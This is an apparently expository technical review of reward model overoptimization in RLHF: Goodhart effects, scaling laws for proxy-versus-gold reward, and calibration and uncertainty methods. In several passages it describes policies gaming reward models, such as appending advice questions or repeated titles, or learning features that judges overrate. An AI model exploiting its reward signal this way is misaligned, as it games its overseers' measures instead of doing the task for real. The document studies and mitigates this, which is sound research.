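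| Responses sampled | KL divergence | Average error of the best score | Predicted preference | True preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 63% | 50% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.88 | 71% | 50% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.17 | 76% | 50% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 1.41 | 80% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1.62 | 83% | 50% |

In every row, the error is about 0.65 times the square root of the KL divergence. Most of the error appears at small n, and each further increase in n adds less.

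Real responses differ in quality, so selection usually finds some real improvement along with the lucky errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the division. If true quality has variance V and the errors have variance N, both normal and independent, a response that scores x above average is better than average by only

x × V / (V + N).

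If V = 0.75 and N = 0.25, the best of 16 responses scores 1.77 above average, but its true quality is only 1.32 above average, so the score overstates the gain by 0.44. Gao and colleagues call this effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

In this simple case, a developer could remove the error for any n by dividing all the margins by a temperature of 1.33. No single temperature works once prompts differ in how much the quality of their responses varies. For 16 equally good responses, every margin should shrink to zero, but on a prompt where some responses are excellent and others terrible, the margins need almost no shrinking.

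Because V / (V + N) is never negative, a higher score would never mean a worse response on average if lucky errors of this kind were the only problem. Selection would make the reward model's predictions too optimistic, but people would still like the summaries at least as much as before. The decline that Stiennon and colleagues observed must have some other cause.

### Responses absent from the data

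The comparisons used to train the 2020 reward model came mostly from policies with low KL divergence. Only about 2,600 of the 47,000 included summaries from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which had a divergence of 1.8. The strongest best-of-n policy in the data, which chose from 63 samples, had a divergence of 3.2. At a divergence of 250, the reward model was scoring text very unlike anything the annotators had judged.

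A reward model's errors can be correlated across prompts. Stiennon and colleagues tested a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model on posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories. When they added "What should I do?" to the end of a reference summary, the model scored the altered version higher about 66% of the time, although these posts don't ask for advice. About two-thirds of the posts in the whole dataset are about relationships or relationship advice, where such a question often belongs. A policy that learns to add the question to every summary gains reward on many prompts at once, and the error doesn't average out across prompts as random errors would.

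A larger reward model doesn't reliably solve this. The 6.7-billion-parameter model preferred the summary with the added question only about 26% of the time. But given a post's title and the same title repeated twice, it chose the repeated version 42% of the time, compared with 15% for the smaller model.

Best-of-n is less able to exploit such weaknesses because it can make a given response at most n times as likely as before. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and each update starts from the policy the last one produced. To match the KL divergence of 19 that PPO reached in the 2020 project, best-of-n would need nearly 500 million samples per post. This comparison is loose because some of PPO's divergence comes from changes that don't affect the score.

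This kind of failure can also occur on familiar text. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no set of Bradley–Terry scores can match people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which policy wrote the compared responses. In the earlier case, 80% of people prefer response A to B, 80% prefer B to C and 80% prefer A to C. If the policy writes B most of the time, nearly all the informative comparisons are between A and B or between B and C. The best fit then matches those two pairs and predicts that 94% of people prefer A to C, instead of the actual 80%.

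Suppose training changes the policy so that it mostly writes A and C. The reward model will be wrong by 14 points on the comparison that matters most, even though A and C both appeared in its training data and the annotators haven't changed their minds. Training it on new comparisons from the current policy would lower the margin between A and C to about 1.39, but it would then fit pairs that include B less well.

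### A second reward model in place of people

Measuring these effects precisely takes a huge number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues, also at OpenAI, replaced the annotators with a 6-billion-parameter reward model trained on human comparisons. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the policies' responses.

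The gold model's labels recorded only which response it scored higher. Like majority votes from a very large panel, such labels push the proxy toward extreme margins. After the experiments, Gao and colleagues corrected for this with temperature scaling, rescaling each proxy's scores to fit the gold model's probabilities on held-out pairs. Despite the good fit on ordinary pairs, the proxy's score still diverged from the gold score as optimization continued.

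In both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL divergence and fit one curve to each method:

Best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how fast the returns diminish. Both constants differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the score peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples, and returns to its starting value at 25. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Gao and colleagues point out that this curve can't be right at the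 very beginning, where its slope is infinite.

The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the curve predicted the new results well. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score, though it appeared eventually to grow roughly in proportion to d. The errors in the selection example grow in the same way.

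Larger proxies led to results that scored higher with the gold model. With the policy and the amount of data held fixed, both constants in the best-of-n curve changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the constant a had the same value for every proxy, and only b changed. At least in this setting, a developer could therefore use results from small reward models to estimate the peak for a larger one.

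More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, whereas repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference. There was also weak evidence that proxies with the same log loss on held-out pairs withstand best-of-1,000 sampling equally well, whatever their size and amount of data. If that is true, a developer can learn something about a reward model's robustness from its held-out loss before optimizing against it.

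Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters exploited the proxy's mistakes to a similar degree. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same size.

The two optimization methods used very different amounts of KL divergence, but they differed much less when compared at the same proxy score. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that human judges rated PPO and best-of-n policies about equally good at a given average reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning had the larger gap between predicted and actual preference at first but reached a higher peak. KL divergence is therefore useful for tracking a single training method, but a limit chosen for best-of-n would be far too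 strict for PPO.

The KL penalty kept the policy from moving as far, but at any given divergence the gold score was about the same with or without it, so stopping training early would have worked as well. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. They used no penalty in their other reinforcement learning runs, where they expected the scale of the proxy's scores to have little effect on training because the optimization algorithm adjusts for it. The overoptimization in those runs was thus probably a failure to order responses correctly, and better-scaled margins alone would not have prevented it.

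All these measurements are of lost reward according to a model, so they don't show how often people would have preferred the responses. Gao and colleagues also rescaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1, so the logistic function can't convert a loss of 0.5 on their graphs into a preference probability. The proxies may well share some of the gold model's blind spots, since they learned from its labels and belong to the same GPT-3 family. If they do, the curves understate the problem, as Anthropic's split-data test could.

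### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how their constants depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They find that the achievable gain with M comparisons and a KL divergence of K grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

Their proof treats the quality of each possible response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Two limits then apply. A policy that moves by K can improve average quality by at most s√(2K), even with perfect information about quality. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, so a policy that relies on them can do no better than find the best of those. If every response suits every prompt, this second limit is s√(2·log(1 + 2M)).

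The second limit rises slowly with the number of comparisons. It is 4.9 standard deviations for 65,000 comparisons, about as many as the summarization project collected in total, and 5.2 for 300,000, so more than four times the labelling raises it by only about 6%. Once K passes the logarithm of the number of comparisons, moving further can't raise the ceiling and gives the policy more chances to exploit errors.

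The assumption of independent quality is unrealistic, because a reward model that learns that clear writing is good can apply this to responses nobody has compared. Developers therefore shouldn't treat the formula's stopping point as exact, but its general shape fit the experiments. Like Gao and colleagues four years earlier, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model as the gold standard instead of human judgments. Theirs was an open model with 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold score and did better than the alternatives they tried. It also held when they added random noise to the labels.

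*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and related methods, which train without a separate reward model, when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. A quadratic curve in d fits about equally well, so the data don't favour either formula. *RePO* (2025) reports the same rise and fall for another such method, again with a model as judge. The pattern isn't specific to PPO or to OpenAI's models, but none of these experiments compares a predicted probability with what people choose either.

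### Human evaluations since then

The summarization experiment used small models by current standards and a narrow task, so a developer can't use its curves to estimate how overconfident a modern reward model becomes. The question still matters in practice. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses preference reward models as the main reward for open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer. A brief search found no human evaluations from 2025 or 2026 that compare predicted with observed preference under optimization, though some may exist.

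*DualEval* (2026) tests two reward models against human choices on prompts from an online arena where people vote between responses. The better model picked the response people chose in 74% of coding pairs and 88% of mathematics pairs, and the other did so in 57% and 71%. These figures measure accuracy rather than calibration, and the responses didn't come from policies optimized against the two models.

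To check LMArena's *Preference Proxy Evaluations* benchmark, Frick and colleagues generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts and had each reward model choose among them. They trained a separate policy by DPO on each reward model's choices, then collected 12,190 blind votes from people comparing the policies. They did not test the reward models' probabilities.

Votes like these could be used to test a reward model's predicted win rates. With about 190 votes for each pair of policies, an observed win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points. If a reward model predicted that the policy optimized against it would beat another 71% of the time, and people were evenly split, the prediction would be off by almost six standard errors. A developer would only need to have the reward model score the same responses that people voted on and average the resulting probabilities.

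## Calibration measured on a policy's own answers

Human votes on the responses of an optimized policy are scarce, but in mathematics a program can check every final answer against an answer key. A developer can therefore compare predicted probabilities with actual correctness throughout training. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) did this in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* for a judge built by their company, FuturixAI. The judge predicts whether a single answer is correct rather than which of two answers people prefer.

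### A frozen judge in a mathematics run

The judge is a language model with about 26 billion parameters and an extra output layer that assigns probabilities to a list of options. Given a problem and an answer, it divides the probability between "correct" and "incorrect". The order of the options can affect the result, so the researchers ask in both orders and average the results. They then apply Platt scaling, which multiplies the log odds of "correct", log(p / (1 − p)), by a constant a, adds a constant b, and converts the result back to a probability.

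Fitting a and b on 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models to mathematics problems gave a = 1.04 and b = −0.56. An initial probability of 0.50 therefore becomes 0.36. Here b can be nonzero because "correct" and "incorrect" are not interchangeable, unlike the two responses in a preference pair.

The researchers froze both numbers and used the result as the reward for training a policy, Qwen3-1.7B. In each of 100 steps, the policy wrote 8 answers to each of 32 problems, for a total of 25,600 answers. The researchers graded all of them against the answer key but did not use those grades in the reward. For comparison, a second run used a judge based on the same underlying language model, with the same prompt and the same labelled answers. This judge had no extra output layer, and the researchers read its verdict from the probabilities it assigned to the option letters as its next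 token.

| On-policy measure | FuturixAI judge | Token-probability judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUROC, correct against wrong answers | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Average reward minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |

Both judges were underconfident on average, and this changed little over the 100 steps (last row). If the policy had been learning to exploit a judge, the reward would have risen faster than accuracy, and the gap would have risen toward zero and then become positive. ECE can't be smaller than the absolute average gap, so roughly 0.05 of the FuturixAI judge's 0.074 ECE comes from rating answers too low overall.

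An error of that kind does little harm in this training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for the 8 answers to the same problem, so adding 0.05 to all 8 rewards changes nothing.

The policy's accuracy on 500 held-out problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for a policy trained on the answer key and 72.8% for one trained on random rewards. With the token-probability judge, it reached 75.5%. The 1.3-point difference between the two judges has a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1, so the experiment doesn't show that better calibration produced a better policy. One reason may be that in 57% of the groups all 8 answers were right or all 8 were wrong, so neither judge's scores could favor right answers over wrong ones in those groups.

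The flat gap is the most direct evidence so far that a reward can stay roughly calibrated while a policy trains on it, but this was a fairly easy test. Anthropic's two reward models began to disagree only after about 150,000 training samples, nearly six times as many as in this run. The judge was also about 15 times larger than the policy, which probably made its errors hard to exploit. Agnihotri and Kapoor used a single random seed and only mathematics problems, and they were testing their own company's product. Correctness is also a simpler target than preference, because people can split 60 to 40 over which response they prefer, while an answer key gives one correct answer.

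### Why the correction failed on hard problems

The judge was no longer well calibrated when the problems changed. The researchers trained a new policy for 50 steps, with the same a and b, only on the 1,758 training problems where the untrained policy got at most 3 of 8 answers right. The judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The ECE was 0.11, and the judge had gone from underconfident to overconfident.

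Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this to fitting the correction on answers of mixed difficulty, 36% of which were correct. To see why that share matters, suppose a judge's score depends only on whether an answer looks right, and that 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones do. If 36% of answers are correct, then 69% of those that look right are correct, and 12% of those that look wrong. A correction fitted on these answers will keep predicting 0.69 and 0.12 even when the policy or the problems change.

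| Share of answers that are correct | Correct among those that look right | Correct among those that look wrong | Average of the frozen predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 69% | 12% | 0.36 |
| 17% | 45% | 5% | 0.30 |
| 70% | 90% | 37% | 0.48 |

The judge in the second row is exactly as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as in the first. Its predictions are too high because most of the answers that look right to it now come from the much larger pool of wrong answers. The average of 0.30 is close to the 0.28 the researchers observed, though the real judge has much more information than this one.

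The last row may explain why the judge was underconfident in the main run. The policy's held-out accuracy in that run was above 70%, so its training answers were probably correct far more often than the 36% in the labelled set. The real underestimate was much smaller than the one in the table, as one would expect from a better judge. If 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones looked right, the frozen predictions in the last row would average 0.63 instead of 0.48.

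If only the share of correct answers changes, a developer can repair the correction without refitting it and needs only an estimate of the new share. The log odds of a correct answer are −0.58 at 36% and −1.59 at 17%, so the developer lowers b by 1.01. This changes 0.69 to 0.45 and 0.12 to 0.05, the right values for the second row.

In practice the answers change in other ways too. When the researchers applied the correction fitted on mathematics to programming problems, where 60% of answers were correct, the ECE was 0.142. The higher share of correct answers should have made the judge underconfident, but only 74% of the answers it had rated above 0.9 before correction were right. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a model that reads code without running it can't predict which hidden tests the code will fail. Raising b to allow for the higher share would have made this overconfidence worse.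 Refitting on 100 labelled programming answers reduced the ECE to 0.090, still higher than in the main run.

The policy trained on hard problems reached 74.1% on the held-out set, against 75.3% for one trained on the same problems with the answer key. The interval for this difference includes zero, but Agnihotri and Kapoor read the difference as a real shortfall and blame the overconfidence. Overconfidence is only part of the explanation, because the reward in this run also gave wrong answers partial credit for the steps before their first error. Correct answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, and some of the narrowing of this gap was deliberate.

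### Choosing which answers to label

The researchers propose recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, which would probably bring the average prediction close to the true accuracy. The judge might still be unsafe to optimize against, because labelled samples of typical answers rarely include the unusual ones that a judge badly overrates. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem in detail.

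Suppose that 1 answer in 1,000 from the starting policy is bad in a way the judge misses, and that the judge scores such answers 1 point higher than good ones. The judge looks excellent on a random sample of the starting policy's answers, because even 100 labelled answers have less than a 10% chance of including a bad one. But with a KL coefficient β of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a bad answer by e^10, or about 22,000, and so writes bad answers 96% of the time.

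Dandapanthula and colleagues propose drawing the answers for labelling from a different distribution, called the envelope, which favours answers that optimization could make common. They consider every reward function close to the current judge and the policy each would produce. An answer's chance of selection is proportional to the highest probability any of these policies gives it. One way to sample from the envelope is to train a policy against the uncorrected judge, generate answers from it, and keep the answers that are rarer under that policy with higher probability.

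In their simplified model with K different bad answers, about 2(K + 1)·log(K/δ) labels are enough to find and correct all of them with probability 1 − δ, no matter how rarely the starting policy writes them. If the labels are on the starting policy's answers instead, the number needed grows as bad answers become rarer. The team also reports that recalibration on envelope samples reduced reward hacking in writing clinical notes and in a task designed to provoke flattery of the user, but recalibration on the starting policy's samples did not. The theory assumes that the true reward is close to the judge's, which they acknowledge typically can't be verified.

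### Why a single score is not a preference probability

Agnihotri and Kapoor also tested an ordinary reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, on fixed sets of answers from five domains. They converted its score for each answer into a probability with the logistic function. These probabilities averaged 0.90, but only 47% of the answers were correct. The ECE was 0.455.

This severe apparent overconfidence comes from misreading the score as the probability that an answer is correct. The logistic function, when applied to one score instead of a margin, gives the chance of beating a hypothetical response with a score of 0, and that zero point is arbitrary. Subtracting 2.32 from every score would turn 0.90 into 0.47 without changing any preference prediction. Being preferred is also different from being correct, since people can prefer one of two wrong answers.

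The reward model does well on pairs of responses. On RM-Bench, where the better response often differs only subtly from the worse one, it picked the better response 95.1% of the time, compared with 89.1% for the FuturixAI judge. After calibration on 100 labels each, the reward model's expected calibration error on these pairs was 0.022 and the judge's was 0.030.

The same number of labels also cut the reward model's ECE on single answers to 0.073. But the reward model was much worse than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.708 compared with 0.809. This may be partly because the free constant can vary from prompt to prompt. Platt scaling shifts every score by the same amount, so it can correct the constant's average level but not its variation between prompts.

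### Matching win rates between chatbots to human votes

Where no answer key exists, one can still check a reward model's average predictions against human votes. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, use ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the responses of two anonymous chatbots. Each chatbot has an Elo rating, a measure borrowed from chess. If chatbots O and R have ratings E_O and E_R, the expected share of votes for O, counting a tie as half, is

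P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_R − E_O)/400)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, where 400 rating points equal a margin of 2.30. The researchers estimate the same quantity with the reward model by having both chatbots respond to the same prompts, converting the margin on each prompt to a preference probability, and averaging the probabilities.

One of the chatbots is a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had trained further on preference data with a method called SimPO. It had a rating of 1216, while OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had about 1273, so people should prefer the Gemma model about 42% of the time. Zhu and colleagues report how far the reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 was from this figure, using a measure they call the mismatch degree:

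|P̂ − P| / max(P, 1 − P),

where P̂ is the win rate according to the reward model. The mismatch degree was 0.639, which means that the reward model gave the Gemma model a win rate of about 79%. Four other reward models also overrated it, by varying amounts. The overrated chatbots in the study had typically been through preference optimization, as one would expect if they had learned to produce whatever reward models overrate.

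To correct the reward model, the researchers first find one number Δ to add to all the overrated chatbot's scores so that the reward model's win rate matches the human one. They then label the response with the higher adjusted score as the winner in each of 20,000 pairs and train the reward model further on these labels. The table compares this with other ways of training the Skywork model.

| Further training | Mismatch degree | RM-Bench, chat | RM-Bench, average |
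|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 68.7% | 69.9% |
| Same pairs, original scores | not given | 68.9% | 70.0% |
| Same pairs, adjusted scores (CHARM) | 0.03 | 73.9% | 71.5% |
| About 55,000 real Arena votes | 0.459 | 56.9% | 60.4% |

A mismatch of 0.03 puts the predicted win rate within 2 points of the human win rate. The second row shows that the gain came from the adjustment, not the extra training. The average gain over all five reward models was smaller, about 0.7 points, and the model with the least initial mismatch got slightly worse. DPO with the corrected Skywork model also raised the share of instructions that a 7-billion-parameter policy followed on a standard test from 72.1% to 74.5%, while DPO with the original model raised it to 72.3%.

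Real votes gave much worse results, which is surprising for a method meant to match human preferences. Zhu and colleagues attribute the remaining mismatch to the small number of votes involving the overrated chatbot. The loss of accuracy may instead arise because Arena voters reward style, while RM-Bench tests whether a model can ignore it.

A single offset can bring the overall win rate to 42% while the reward model stays overconfident on some prompts and underconfident on others. When the researchers sorted the prompts by type, the mismatch degree ranged from 0.322 for mathematics and reasoning to 0.894 for factual questions, corresponding to predicted win rates of just over 60% and about 94%. A separate offset for each type raised the RM-Bench average from 71.4% to 72.3%. However, the researchers used the same overall ratings as the target for every type, and people may like the Gemma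 model better for some types of prompt than for others.

The correction also affected style. Before it, emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in winning responses as in losing ones, and afterwards 0.6 times as often. This change may be right for a chatbot that overuses emojis, but it could teach the reward model to undervalue well-placed ones from other chatbots. Still, the win-rate predictions moved closer to human votes for two chatbots that the correction hadn't used.

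CHARM suits comparisons between finished chatbots. A policy still in training has no Elo rating, and it would change before people had voted on enough of its responses to establish one.

### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to keep up with a changing policy without collecting any new labels. They retrain the reward model on the old comparisons but give more weight to those the current policy would be likely to produce. For a comparison between responses a and b, the log loss is multiplied by

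w = (π(a) / π₀(a)) × (π(b) / π₀(b)),

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the policy that wrote the old responses.

In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, suppose the original policy writes them with probabilities 10%, 80% and 10%, and the current one with 45%, 10% and 45%. A comparison of A with C gets a weight of 4.5 × 4.5, or about 20, while a comparison of A with B gets 4.5 × 0.125, or about 0.56. The comparison of A with C, which now matters most, therefore counts 36 times as much as before relative to the comparison of A with B. With enough data, the reward model ends up with the same margins as if people had compared the current policy's responses. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the reweighted loss converges to the best achievable loss on the current policy's responses, whereas ordinary training generally does not, however many old comparisons there are.

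Large weights make the estimate noisy. The error bound in the proof is proportional to the largest weight and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so a largest weight of 20 requires 400 times as much data as a largest weight of 1 for the same guarantee. The weights are far more extreme for real text, because the ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the current policy is 10% more likely to write each of 100 tokens, the ratio for the whole response is nearly 14,000.

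The researchers therefore raise the weights to the power of 0.001 in their language model experiments, which almost eliminates their effect. A comparison with a raw weight of one in a million still counts 98.6% as much as one with a weight of 1.

In these experiments, they trained policies in stages of 100,000 samples and retrained the reward model between stages. They also measured the KL penalty from the policy at the start of each stage instead of from the original policy. The table shows how often another reward model preferred the trained policy's responses to reference responses.

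| Policy and task | Standard training | Three stages with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains are large on summaries and small on chat. The reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which Zhu and colleagues found to badly overrate the Gemma chatbot, supplied both the training labels and the final judgments. Some of the gain could come from features that this model scores highly but people don't value. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano supplied both instead, the smallest Pythia model's win rate still rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Neither test involved people or measured calibration.

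The weights probably did not produce these gains. In a single-seed test with the smallest model, standard training reached 59.6%. Keeping the first reward model and changing only the KL penalty raised this to 67.5%, while the full method reached 68.6% after two stages and 71.7% after three. Most of the two-stage gain therefore came from the new penalty. The rest might come from simply replacing the reward model, since a new one may not share the errors that the policy had learned to exploit. The reported comparisons don't include retraining with equal weights, which would test this. In another test, powers from 0.001 to 0.03 all beat standard training, but stronger weighting gave no consistent benefit.

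The clearer evidence for reweighting comes from a toy problem in which the researchers used the full weights. The policy chooses a point on a plane, and the reward model is a tiny neural network. The first reward model became inaccurate as the policy moved away from its starting region, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. Retraining on the reweighted old data made the reward model accurate near the policy's new position, and after three rounds the policy was close to the optimum. But the starting policy had spread its choices widely enough to include some near the optimum. With language models, the old comparisons may contain nothing like what the policy now writes, and reweighting can't supply the missing judgments.

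## A summarization ensemble that was calibrated but did not know its errors

A developer whose policy has moved beyond the old comparisons eventually has to pay for new labels, and it would help to know which pairs the reward model is most likely to get wrong. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) of DeepMind tested whether disagreement among several reward models identifies those pairs. They used the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected at OpenAI.

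### The ensemble and its calibration

Every member of the ensemble began as a copy of the same pretrained language model. Gleave and Irving replaced each copy's final layer with a randomly initialized one that outputs a reward, then fine-tuned the whole network. For each member, they also set the weight of each comparison to 2 or 0 by a separate coin flip and kept it fixed throughout training. Each member therefore trained on about half of the comparisons, and any two members had about half of theirs in common.

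The language models were small models from the same family as DeepMind's Gopher, with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The Reddit data had 92,858 comparisons for training, 33,083 for validation and 50,719 for testing. Another 2,284 comparisons of news summaries, from CNN and the Daily Mail, served only to test the models on unfamiliar text. The largest model agreed with the human label on 64.8% of the Reddit test pairs and 65.9% of the news pairs, so the news articles were not a severe test.

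Reliability diagrams showed that the predictions were well calibrated overall and that calibration improved with larger models and more training data. Gleave and Irving don't give an ECE. LeVine and colleagues later found an ECE of 14.5% for a different reward model on comparisons from the same OpenAI project, so this data alone doesn't ensure good calibration.

### Disagreement against error

A single human vote isn't enough to measure the error in a model's predicted probability for a pair, so Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human data and treated its probabilities as the truth. If this "oracle" predicted a 70% chance that a summary would be preferred, the summary won its simulated label with a probability of 70%. They then trained an ensemble on a subset of the data with these labels. Because the oracle generated the labels, Gleave and Irving knew the correct probability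 for every pair.

They measured error by the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's. With q for the oracle's probability and p for the ensemble's, one direction of the divergence is

q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

If the oracle's probability is 0.70, the error is 0 for a prediction of 0.70, about 0.08 for 0.50 and about 0.32 for 0.95. Predicting 0.50 on an evenly divided pair counts as no error, even though any single label is equally likely to go either way, so the measure captures only what the ensemble failed to learn.

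Gleave and Irving measured disagreement as the variance of the members' probabilities on a pair. They calculated the Spearman correlation between disagreement and error, which is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.25 with 3 members and reached at most 0.36, with 42 members. Larger language models did modestly better. Giving the members different data seemed to help slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

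Squaring 0.36 gives 0.13, so disagreement explains at most 13% of the variation in the ranking of errors. If error and disagreement were related as in a joint normal distribution, a developer who relabelled the half of the pairs with the most disagreement would catch about 62% of the half with the largest errors, compared with 50% from picking pairs at random.

Good calibration does not conflict with this weak correlation. Here is an invented example with three reward models and 300 pairs.

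| Pairs | Members' predictions | Average prediction | True share | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

The ensemble predicts 0.7 for all 300 pairs, and people prefer the favoured response 70% of the time overall, so it is perfectly calibrated. But 200 of its predictions are off by 0.2, and its members disagree only on the 100 pairs where their average is right.

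Each member's error on a pair has a part that all the members share and a part of its own, and only the second part makes their predictions differ. Averaging n independent errors divides their variance by n, so with 42 members the members' own parts nearly vanish from the average, and almost all the remaining error is shared. Disagreement can therefore reveal the ensemble's errors only if the members differ most on the pairs where they are all wrong.

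A larger ensemble measures disagreement more precisely. If the members' predictions are roughly normal, a variance estimated from 3 members has a standard error as large as the variance itself, compared with about 22% for 42 members. The added precision alone could account for much of the rise from 0.25 to 0.36. Gleave and Irving suggest, by extrapolation, that ensembles of thousands might be good enough. But if the rise came mainly from better measurement, adding members beyond 42 would help little.

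### Choosing 4,096 pairs to label

Gleave and Irving also tested the ensemble in practice, with the real human labels and the model with 417 million parameters. At each step, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random from the training data and revealed the label of one, until it had 4,096 labels. They compared four ways to choose:

- **Random** choice.
- **Low confidence**, which takes the comparison with a predicted probability nearest 0.5.
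- **Thompson sampling**, which picks a member of the ensemble at random and takes the comparison to which that member gives the highest reward.
- **Variance**, which takes the comparison on which the members' probabilities differ most.

None of the other three significantly beat random choice on the Reddit or news test pairs, either with 4,096 labels or with 1,024.

Selecting low-confidence pairs probably failed because it favours pairs that divide people evenly. Selecting by ensemble disagreement should avoid such pairs, but disagreement correlated only weakly with error, which suggests that it didn't do so reliably. Thompson sampling has a further problem because the 16 candidates come from different posts. Rewards for different prompts aren't comparable, so the highest reward may mean little.

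The experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. Even with all the training data, this model was right on only 61.8% of test pairs, with a 95% interval of ±3 points from five random seeds, so a one-point gain over random selection would be hard to detect. The algorithm could also choose only among existing pairs of summaries, and Gleave and Irving note that new pairs might have been more informative.

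### Whether the members were too alike

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble did poorly because its members were all fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs little data because each member stays close to that model, but staying close also leads the members to make the same mistakes. They suggest training several smaller language models separately, or building uncertainty into pretraining. They did not test this explanation, which would require an ensemble of separately pretrained models.

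They considered two other explanations for the failure to beat random choice. The rule for turning uncertainty into a choice could be at fault, but they think this is unlikely to be the whole reason because the variance rule had worked elsewhere. Or all the comparisons could be about equally informative, in which case no rule could do much better than chance. This is plausible because summarization is a narrow task, but it would not explain the weak correlation in the oracle test, which involved no choice of pairs.

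Christiano, Leike and colleagues reported the earlier success in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained policies to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using people's comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. To choose which pairs of clips people would compare, they drew ten times as many as they needed and kept those on which three reward models disagreed most. By Gleave and Irving's count, this helped in about three quarters of the tasks. Christiano and colleagues call the method a crude approximation and say that it made performance worse in some tasks.

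Their reward models were small networks trained from scratch, which fits the explanation that a shared pretrained model was the problem. But the labels also differed. In the runs that compared chosen with random queries, a program labelled the clips and always picked the one with the higher true reward. These labels had no random variation, so a label could help resolve any disagreement among the models. In the summary data, by contrast, two people often disagree about the same pair.

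A later DeepMind experiment counts against the simplest version of the explanation. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) put an ensemble-like reward model on top of a single frozen language model, Gemini Nano. The versions of the reward model shared every layer except a small network at the end, and a penalty kept each version near its own random starting point so that they stayed different. For each prompt, the algorithm chose two of 100 responses to compare. The best rule for choosing them, double Thompson sampling, draws two versions of the reward model at random and takes the response that each one scores highest. It needed far fewer labels than choosing pairs at random to reach a given win rate.

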